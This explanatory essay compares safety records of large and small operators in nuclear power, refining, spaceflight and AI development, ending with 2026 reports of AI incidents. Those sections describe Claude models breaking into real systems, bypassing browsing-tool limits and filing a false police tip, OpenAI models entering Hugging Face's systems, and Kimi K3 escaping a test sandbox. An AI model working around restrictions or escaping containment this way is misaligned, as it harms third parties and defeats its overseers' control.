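A larger fleet could plausibly help a company run its reactors safely. The economist Paul Joskow argued in 1982 that the industry might be missing economies of scale in safe operation because more than 40 utilities, some very small, had reactors running or under construction. A reactor needs refuelling about every 18 months, so a utility with only one may hire contractors to do it. A company with ten reactors refuels one every couple of months and can keep a permanent team that knows its plants. At FirstEnergy, which brought together reactors from several utilities, plant managers discussed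 potential problems on a conference call every morning.

Davis and Wolfram tried to separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of selling reactors to independent producers. They could do this because some utilities merged without selling their reactors, and some companies ran both sold and unsold plants. They measured electricity output as a percentage of a reactor's design capacity, which rose by about 10 percentage points after a sale. They attribute the gain mainly to shorter outages, as the reactors spent about a third less time shut down.

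Fleet size explained little of this gain. Each additional reactor run by the same company was associated with 0.48 percentage points more output, but the estimate was not statistically significant. The average fleet grew by three or four reactors, which would account for less than 2 of the 10 points. Davis and Wolfram conclude that the sales themselves brought most of the improvement.

The results favour large fleets more among reactors that utilities never sold. These reactors kept their regulated prices, so changes in price regulation could not explain better performance. The estimated benefit of each additional reactor in the fleet was larger than 0.48 points and statistically significant. The benefit seemed no greater when the company's other reactors were of the same type or came from the same manufacturer. Large fleets may therefore gain more from general management and maintenance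 than from knowledge of a particular design, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

These results are about reliability. Preventing breakdowns usually improves safety too, but refueling faster may improve only reliability. Davis and Wolfram did not estimate a separate effect of fleet size on scrams.

### Outages at 47 reactors

The older study by David and colleagues offers a rough, incidental comparison of safety at small and large nuclear operators. Its purpose was to find out whether unplanned outages became less common after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, when the core of Unit 2 partly melted and some radiation escaped.

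A simple count of outages per year could be misleading, because a reactor that is already shut down cannot have another outage. David and colleagues instead modeled the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment while a reactor was running:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + xβ)

Here t is the time since the reactor last started up, and h₀(t) is a pattern of risk common to all reactors. α is specific to one reactor in one period, and x includes the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the reactor was in its first year. They expressed each reactor's risk relative to the average for 1976–79, so a reactor with a relative risk of 2 was twice as likely as average to have an unplanned outage under the same conditions.

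Average risk fell to 0.80 in 1980–85 and 0.51 in 1986–91. The table shows geometric means of the estimates for individual reactors, grouped by how many reactors each utility had in the study.

| | Utilities with one reactor in the study | Utilities with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reactors | 19 | 28 |
| Average relative risk, 1976–79 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Average relative risk, 1986–91 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

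The two groups had almost the same risk in both periods. The comparison is crude, because the study covers only reactors that were in service before 1976, and some utilities in the first group, such as Georgia Power, soon opened a second. The table also does not adjust for reactor size or design. Still, if utilities with several reactors had been much safer on this measure, some difference should have appeared.

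Risk differed far more between individual operators than between the two groups. In 1976–79 the two reactors at Wisconsin Electric had relative risks of 0.34 and 0.27. Commonwealth Edison had six reactors in the study, more than any other utility, and all six had above-average risks, from 1.04 to 1.66. In ten of 11 sets of reactors that shared a site, David and colleagues found no significant differences in the level of risk or in how it changed. They see this as some evidence that management matters, although most neighbouring reactors also had the same design and were about the same age. If management is the reason, a utility with a larger fleet would spread its good or bad practices to more reactors.

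The accident also shows that a good outage record can be misleading. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, had two reactors in the study, and both were among the seven with risks significantly below average in 1976–79. One of them, Three Mile Island's Unit 1, had the lowest risk of all 47, at 0.25. Yet Unit 1 had the same cooling system valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at Unit 2.

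### Reforms after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC inspected plants more closely and required better control rooms and more training. US utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. In the late 1980s, some plants that the NRC considered unsafe shut down for several years.

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, accredits their training and shares lessons from problems at any of the plants. A utility with one new reactor can learn from failures at dozens of others and get help correcting its weaknesses, so an operator's safety depends less on its own experience.

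The timing of the improvement suggests that these reforms helped. Earlier research on reactors' electricity output found that performance improves quickly at first and much more slowly after about ten years. Outage risk instead fell faster after 1985, when most of the reactors were over ten years old and the larger reforms had had time to take effect.

The improvement was also greatest at the worst plants, where regulators and INPO would probably have concentrated their efforts. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. David and colleagues rejected regression to the mean as an explanation because the lowest-risk reactors had not become worse. But if risk was falling across the industry, that could have offset the expected worsening at reactors that had merely been lucky. Regression to the mean may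 therefore explain some of the pattern at individual plants, though not the halving of average risk.

Operators could have reduced outages by keeping reactors running during more malfunctions, which would have made the reactors less safe. David and colleagues think this is unlikely in the United States. Safety systems shut a reactor down automatically when conditions pass set limits, and from 1984 operators had to report every event that activated these systems.

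### A reactor's first years

New reactors usually have many outages during a shakedown period, while staff test and adjust the equipment. David and colleagues allowed for this separately so that it would not distort their comparison of periods. Some of these outages are a sensible precaution, so a new reactor with a high outage rate in its first year is not necessarily as dangerous as an older one with the same rate.

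Over a longer period, staff find and correct faults in the equipment and become better at running and maintaining it. Davis and Wolfram note that researchers usually credit this learning with most of the rise in US reactors' output, from about 50% of capacity in the early 1970s to over 90% in the 2000s. The evidence that outage risk falls with age is less consistent. Nineteen of the 47 reactors in David and colleagues' study had no significant change in outage risk over 16 years, and some of these had low risk from the start. The newest reactor had a lower risk than the oldest in six of the 11 sets of neighbouring reactors and a higher risk in the other five. Since most of these reactors had opened within two years of each other, this comparison could detect only a large effect of age.

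Three Mile Island's Unit 2 had been in commercial service for about three months when its core melted. By then, the 47 reactors in the study had run for roughly 280 reactor-years, of which their first three months made up about 4%. If a serious accident were equally likely at any point in a reactor's life, the chance of it happening that early would be about 4%. This is some reason to suspect that new reactors are more dangerous, but it is one accident, and people noticed the reactor's age only afterwards.

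The owner, General Public Utilities, had been running Unit 1 since 1974 and Oyster Creek in New Jersey since 1969. The valve flaw was not unique to the new reactor. The accident is therefore better evidence about a reactor's early life than about inexperienced companies.

Regulators can also look for weaknesses before a reactor starts. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review, even after adjustment for many other factors. Longer reviews may have given the regulator time to find faults or the owner time to prepare. But reactors with long reviews may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed, for example by opening later and benefiting from lessons learned at earlier plants.

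## Severe accidents at large organisations

Catastrophes are too rare to compare between operators, so researchers have also studied individual disasters and organisations that seem to avoid them. They disagree about whether a large, rich and experienced organisation can make a complex, dangerous technology safe.

### Why Perrow expects accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. He began work on the idea in 1979, when he wrote a paper on Three Mile Island.

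Designers can plan for the failure of each part of a machine, but not for every combination of failures, because there are too many. Ten parts form 45 pairs, 100 parts form 4,950, and the number of larger groups is far higher. In a plant whose parts share pipes, power supplies or space, two small failures can interact in ways that designers did not expect and operators do not at first understand.

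Such surprises need not be dangerous if operators have time to work out what has gone wrong. In what Perrow calls a tightly coupled system, they have little time because there is no slack between steps. A factory that keeps spare stock between its machines can stop one machine and run the rest, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so operators must keep cooling it without interruption.

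Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, staff on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion, so it needs central control and responses planned in advance.

More safeguards may not solve the problem, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Backups are also less useful if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of two alarms fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a power cut or flood also disables both once in 1,000 times, both fail about 11 times in 10,000.

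None of this depends on the size of the firm, since a reactor is just as complex if its owner has only one. Perrow brings in size later, in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), where he argues that consolidation concentrates both dangerous materials and the political power that large companies can use to resist outside control. He would prefer many independent producers, and plants built in separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread. He thinks existing nuclear plants should close because their owners cannot divide them in this way.

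### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick soon joined them. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, the group did fieldwork in the FAA's air traffic control system, on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility with a nuclear plant.

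These organisations trained constantly and had backup equipment and staff. Their staff treated small failures as warnings and distrusted simple explanations. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt operations.

Much of this is expensive, which gives large organisations an advantage over operators such as the small commuter airlines that had no simulator. But the Berkeley group studied only large organisations with good records, so its findings cannot show that size makes an organisation reliable. Good records can also end. In 2018 a PG&E transmission line started a wildfire that killed 85 people.

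### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of the US nuclear arsenal. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings of Soviet attack and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces his comparison of the two views, and the table condenses it.

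| | High-reliability research | Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | Drills and simulations keep operations reliable | Nobody can train for dangers they have not imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from trial and error | Denial and faulty reporting prevent learning |

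Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning from errors had not made the nuclear arsenal safe. It should have been a good case for the high-reliability view, because the armed forces had vast resources, strict discipline and every reason to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. He thought the problems reflected limits on how safe any organisation can be, not incompetence.

Borrie describes several events that fit this conclusion. In November 1979 the US air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and less than seven months later a faulty computer chip gave it another false warning. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted adding safety devices to warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

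Other events fit either view. In 1961 a B-52 dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of them began its detonation sequence. Every safety device failed except a low-voltage switch, which prevented an explosion. Perrow's supporters can cite the accident as an example of multiple failures, and his critics can cite it as evidence that backups work.

The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion does not show that the risk was negligible. If the risk had been 1% a year, the probability of no such explosion between 1945 and 1993 would have been about 62%. Sagan argued that people who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it.

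Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow does not predict how often accidents should happen, so many safe years would not refute his theory. Supporters of the high-reliability view can explain any accident by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable after all.

### Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was the company's largest in the world. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). While restarting a unit after maintenance, workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed about 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed.

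The liquid overflowed into a 1950s vent system that released it into the open air. A pickup truck's engine probably ignited the resulting vapour cloud, which exploded. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent drum.

Several failures combined, as Perrow would expect, but the danger was foreseeable. The tower had overfilled before, and three hours was enough time to stop pumping. The accident therefore looks more like a result of poor management than an unavoidable result of complexity.

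A site owned by a rich company can still be short of staff and equipment, as this refinery evidently was. It made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, yet BP's senior managers asked it to cut its budget by 25% for 2005, after a similar target in 1999. The refinery's manager persuaded them to restore less than half of the cut. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising start-ups.

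BP could also pay for the harm it caused, so it was not judgment-proof. But the people making decisions might leave before the consequences appeared. The refinery had five managers between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed its staff shortly before the explosion noted that managers could put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come on "someone else's watch".

Managers relied on injury rates, which the study of RMP facilities found to be a poor guide to major accidents. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year might be its best ever. But leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

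The company's size also made it harder for warnings to reach the top. A report on 2004 to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety but did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. BP had not applied the lessons of three incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. Knowing the research on high-reliability organisations did not help either. In August 2004 the Texas City refinery's process safety manager gave a presentation that drew on this research and warned that people lose their sense of urgency when accidents are rare.

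In Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, a BP spokesman said the company's own investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor or immediate cause of the accident. The budget cuts could still have made the accident more likely by reducing training and maintenance. An internal BP analysis in 2002 had linked the refinery's equipment problems to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

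Like most accident investigations, the board's report describes a site that failed. If most large refineries also cut budgets and relied on injury rates, finding these practices at Texas City would not show that they caused the explosion. An independent panel found serious safety weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. In 2004 it ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for how much of the time its equipment was available to run, which is some evidence that its problems were not typical of large operators.

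### When success hides danger

In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. In nearly half, it stayed there for more than an hour. None of these start-ups led to a disaster. Operators did not report the high levels, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people see a warning sign, no disaster follows, and they gradually accept the sign as normal. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets.

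Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warnings were hard to read at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected, and each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. The engineers followed NASA's rules and did not hide the damage.

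The space shuttle had made 24 flights without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would be about 38%. The record was therefore weak evidence of safety, but it reassured people at NASA. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers to wait.

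NASA made many changes after the *Challenger* accident, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in a similar way. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it. Vaughan attributes the second accident partly to budget cuts and pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Safety offices also still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. She cautions that hindsight draws attention to the reforms that failed, while nobody sees the accidents that other reforms may have prevented.

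Experience can make an organisation less safe if it treats past success as evidence that a risky practice is safe. A long-established operator has more past successes to reassure it, and its newcomers may accept a risky practice because colleagues have always worked that way. But young firms can make the same mistake, as T2 Laboratories did when it continued production after its early runaway reactions.

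### Fukushima Daiichi

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had run reactors at Fukushima Daiichi since 1971 and was one of the world's largest nuclear operators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. A tsunami then flooded its cooling pumps, electrical equipment and emergency generators, leaving almost none of the generators working. By TEPCO's estimate, damage to the first reactor core began about three hours later. Two more cores suffered damage over the next three days.

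*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that the disaster could have been foreseen and prevented. TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO took no protective measures, and the regulator did not order any.

The commission found that TEPCO had fought new safety rules because they could interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulator lacked the expertise to challenge the industry and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator told operators that they did not have to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

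The findings support Perrow's view that large operators can resist outside control. But TEPCO often acted through the electricity companies' federation, and small firms can also act together, as US fertiliser retailers did after the West explosion. The commission's chairman also blamed features of Japanese culture such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. If he was right, a smaller Japanese utility might have made the same mistakes.

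Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe but unexpected interactions cause an accident anyway, so he does not count Fukushima as one. TEPCO admitted in late 2012 that it had ignored warnings, and Perrow concludes that complexity and tight coupling made the accident worse but did not cause it. He concludes the same about Chernobyl and Bhopal. By his account, then, better management could have prevented some of the worst industrial disasters.

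Complexity did help the accident spread. Unit 4 was already shut down for inspection, but hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed into Unit 4's building through the ventilation system and exploded. Explosions at some units also interrupted work to save other units.

### The chance of an accident and its scale

Risk depends on the probability of an accident and the harm it would cause. A large operator could therefore have fewer accidents than several small ones and still cause as much harm. According to the chemical data, doubling a site's stock might raise its five-year chance of an accident only from 4% to 4.4%. The table applies those figures to 200 tons of a chemical and assumes any accident releases everything on site.

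| | Two sites with 100 tons each | One site with 200 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents in five years | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| Expected release in five years | 8 tons | 8.8 tons |
| Release in a single accident | 100 tons | 200 tons |

The single large site would have about half as many accidents but a slightly larger expected release. Harm could rise faster than the amount released if a larger cloud reached a town that a smaller one would miss. In that case, the large site would look safer by number of accidents even though it was more dangerous.

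The scale of an accident depends on how much hazard is in one place, not on the owner's size. But companies often grow by building more units on the same site. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors, and one flood threatened several of them at once. The accident forced about 150,000 people to leave their homes.

Six reactors on separate coasts would have been less likely to flood together, but the chance of at least one flooding would have been higher. If each site had an independent 1% chance of a severe flood in a decade, the chance of at least one flood would be about 6%, compared with 1% for a single site. A shared site can also be cheaper to protect, because one sea wall can serve all its reactors if the owner builds it high enough.

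## Safety practice at large and small AI developers

AI companies have no accident record comparable to those of airlines, chemical sites and nuclear plants. Researchers compare the companies mainly by what they publish about safety, how their models behave in tests and which incidents have become public.

### What counts as small

An AI developer can be small in staff, revenue, computing power or model capability, and these measures rank companies differently. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud are, or belong to, technology giants with large incomes from other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, earn their money mainly from AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France have far fewer staff than the giants. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power but not many people, so a company with few staff can still come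 close to the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached.

Moonshot AI has a small staff, but its latest model is competitive with those of larger developers, at least in programming. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Moonshot's previous model was well behind the leading US models in hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

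Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the most advanced models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A company can also catch up by training its model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot's own staff and computing power are a poor guide to how powerful its models are.

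### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

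| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
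| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The three developers that belong to technology giants scored 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87, all below Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rich parent company does not guarantee a good grade. The ranking matches capability more closely than parent company wealth, because the top three companies also make the most capable models. The widest gap between neighbours in the ranking is between Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same top three companies and the rest.

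The index cannot show how safe small developers are in general, because it leaves most of them out. The institute chose nine companies, mainly for the capability of their models, and Moonshot is not among them. Rose's study of airlines had a similar limitation.

Openness also affects the grades. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the first five places. The chance of this would be 1 in 126 if answering were unrelated to rank. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is one of the 37 indicators. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

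Country may also confound the comparison. None of the three Chinese companies scored above a D-. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge these companies only by American and European publishing habits. The experts thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected the rules they operate under rather than their own safety work. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws, so strict laws do not ensure a good grade.

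### Frameworks, tests and safety staff

Many developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full one.

A framework may not stop a dangerous release. The experts found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release without the agreement of top executives. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

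Four of the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had pledged to pause if their models came close to certain dangers, but all four have since loosened or dropped those pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

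Companies differ more in how they test models before release. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broad set of tests and works with various outside testers. They praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. xAI had no test results on AI research. The four companies without a full framework all got an F for risk assessment.

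Developers often report their tests in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and known risks. Anthropic publishes one with every new model, and a broader risk report every three to six months. Moonshot published a launch post instead of a technical report when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Safety staff are harder to compare, because none of the 37 indicators measures their number. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Alibaba has one team working on the safety of its Qwen models and another on security across the company. Even a headcount would be hard to interpret, because testing one model for dangerous abilities takes about the same work at a small company as at a large one. Ten safety researchers would be 5% of a company with 200 employees and 0.2% of one with 5,000, so a small company may need to put a larger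 share of its staff on safety to do the same tests.

### A grade is not an accident rate

The index mostly grades companies on what they publish and promise. Only one of its 37 indicators directly covers serious incidents involving a company's products, and it also covers the company's response. Anthropic has the highest grade, yet in 2026 it disclosed four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. A company could also ignore an excellent framework it has written, or take great care but publish little about it.

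The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report. It cannot assess how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue safety culture. Some indicators are only loosely related to preventing accidents, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

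To show that the grades predict safety, researchers would have to find that companies with higher grades later have fewer accidents. Elliott and colleagues were able to run this kind of test on everyday injury rates at chemical sites. Nobody can yet do the same for the index, because it covers only nine AI companies and there is no agreed count of accidents.

Other ratings add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, ranks companies' safety frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the safety-framework part of its index, so the two ratings would tend to agree even if both were wrong.

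Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a newer tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. Open-weight models did worst. This may reflect openness more than developer size, because large developers such as Meta and Alibaba have also released open-weight models.

### Government tests

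The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models from several developers. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 capability tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones and more likely to follow malicious instructions. The researchers called the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

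CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

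These evaluations compare Chinese companies with American ones, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. DeepSeek differs from OpenAI in its country, staff and practice of publishing model weights, and any of these could explain weaker safeguards. The choice of models also reflects American policy aims. A White House plan directs CAISI, which is also tasked with advancing American leadership in AI, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Results for smaller American and European developers on the same tests would help separate the effect of size from that of nationality.

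A less capable model can do less damage, which offsets some of the danger of weak safeguards. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. UK AISI therefore describes the growing hacking ability of such models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Moonshot's missing hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot deliberately made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model worse at hacking before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its open-weight models to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

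The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Its predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the precautions, training would therefore have raised the score by 57.5 points. The precautions removed about a sixth of that gain, or 9.5 points, which left the released model 48 points above its predecessor.

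Moonshot gave up capability for safety, which is a counterexample to the idea that only large developers do so. Maier considers Moonshot's account of this unusual for a model launch. Moonshot had a stronger reason to act during training than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Such a company can block users, watch for misuse and improve its safeguards later, but Moonshot loses most of that control once it publishes the weights.

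Moonshot may also have been responding to regulation it expected. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. The proposal itself is unlikely to be the cause, because Moonshot must have prepared its training data well before then.

### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Large developers have disclosed most of the known incidents from 2026. In the first to attract wide attention, OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the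 internet.

The search had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder events. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access code, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and evaded the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic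 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and that the police never received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic nearly 12 weeks later. Most of the behaviour followed a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

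The most powerful models may be harder to control. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

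OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

The article is evidence of serious concern, but its sources do not show how many employees share that concern, and concern alone does not establish that an incident occurred. Reporters also cover Anthropic and OpenAI more than smaller companies, where staff may have the same fears. Still, the largest developers train the strongest models, so a small developer with a weaker model may not yet face the same problem.

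### Why incident counts mislead

A list of known incidents would make Anthropic look like one of the most dangerous developers and Mistral one of the safest. Correcting this would require a common measure of exposure, and none exists. Even at one company, the incident rate depends almost entirely on what counts as exposure. Three break-ins in 141,000 hacking tests is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million transcripts of all kinds is about 0.008 per million, more than 2,500 times lower.

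Companies' models also get very different amounts and kinds of use. A model that millions of people use as an agent has far more chances to do something harmful than one that a few thousand use to answer questions. Developers of open-weight models do not know how much people use them, because the models run on other people's computers.

Disclosure is just as uneven. Anthropic found most of its incidents by searching its own records and then published them, while a company that never searched would have nothing to report. Openness can therefore make a developer look worse, as it can for airlines that report incidents diligently. Outsiders sometimes disclose incidents too. Frontier Security, an outside firm, revealed that Kimi K3 had reached the internet from a closed environment during a British security test, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*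 (2026). But outsiders cannot see a company's internal tests unless the company lets them.

AI companies also have no shared definition of an incident. US aviation law specifies which broken bones make an injury serious, but each AI company decides for itself whether to list a false tip that nobody read alongside a break-in. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. That number is not comparable with Anthropic's four break-ins or its four categories of milder events.

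### Which developers the state laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and all of them put the heaviest duties on large companies.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
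| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

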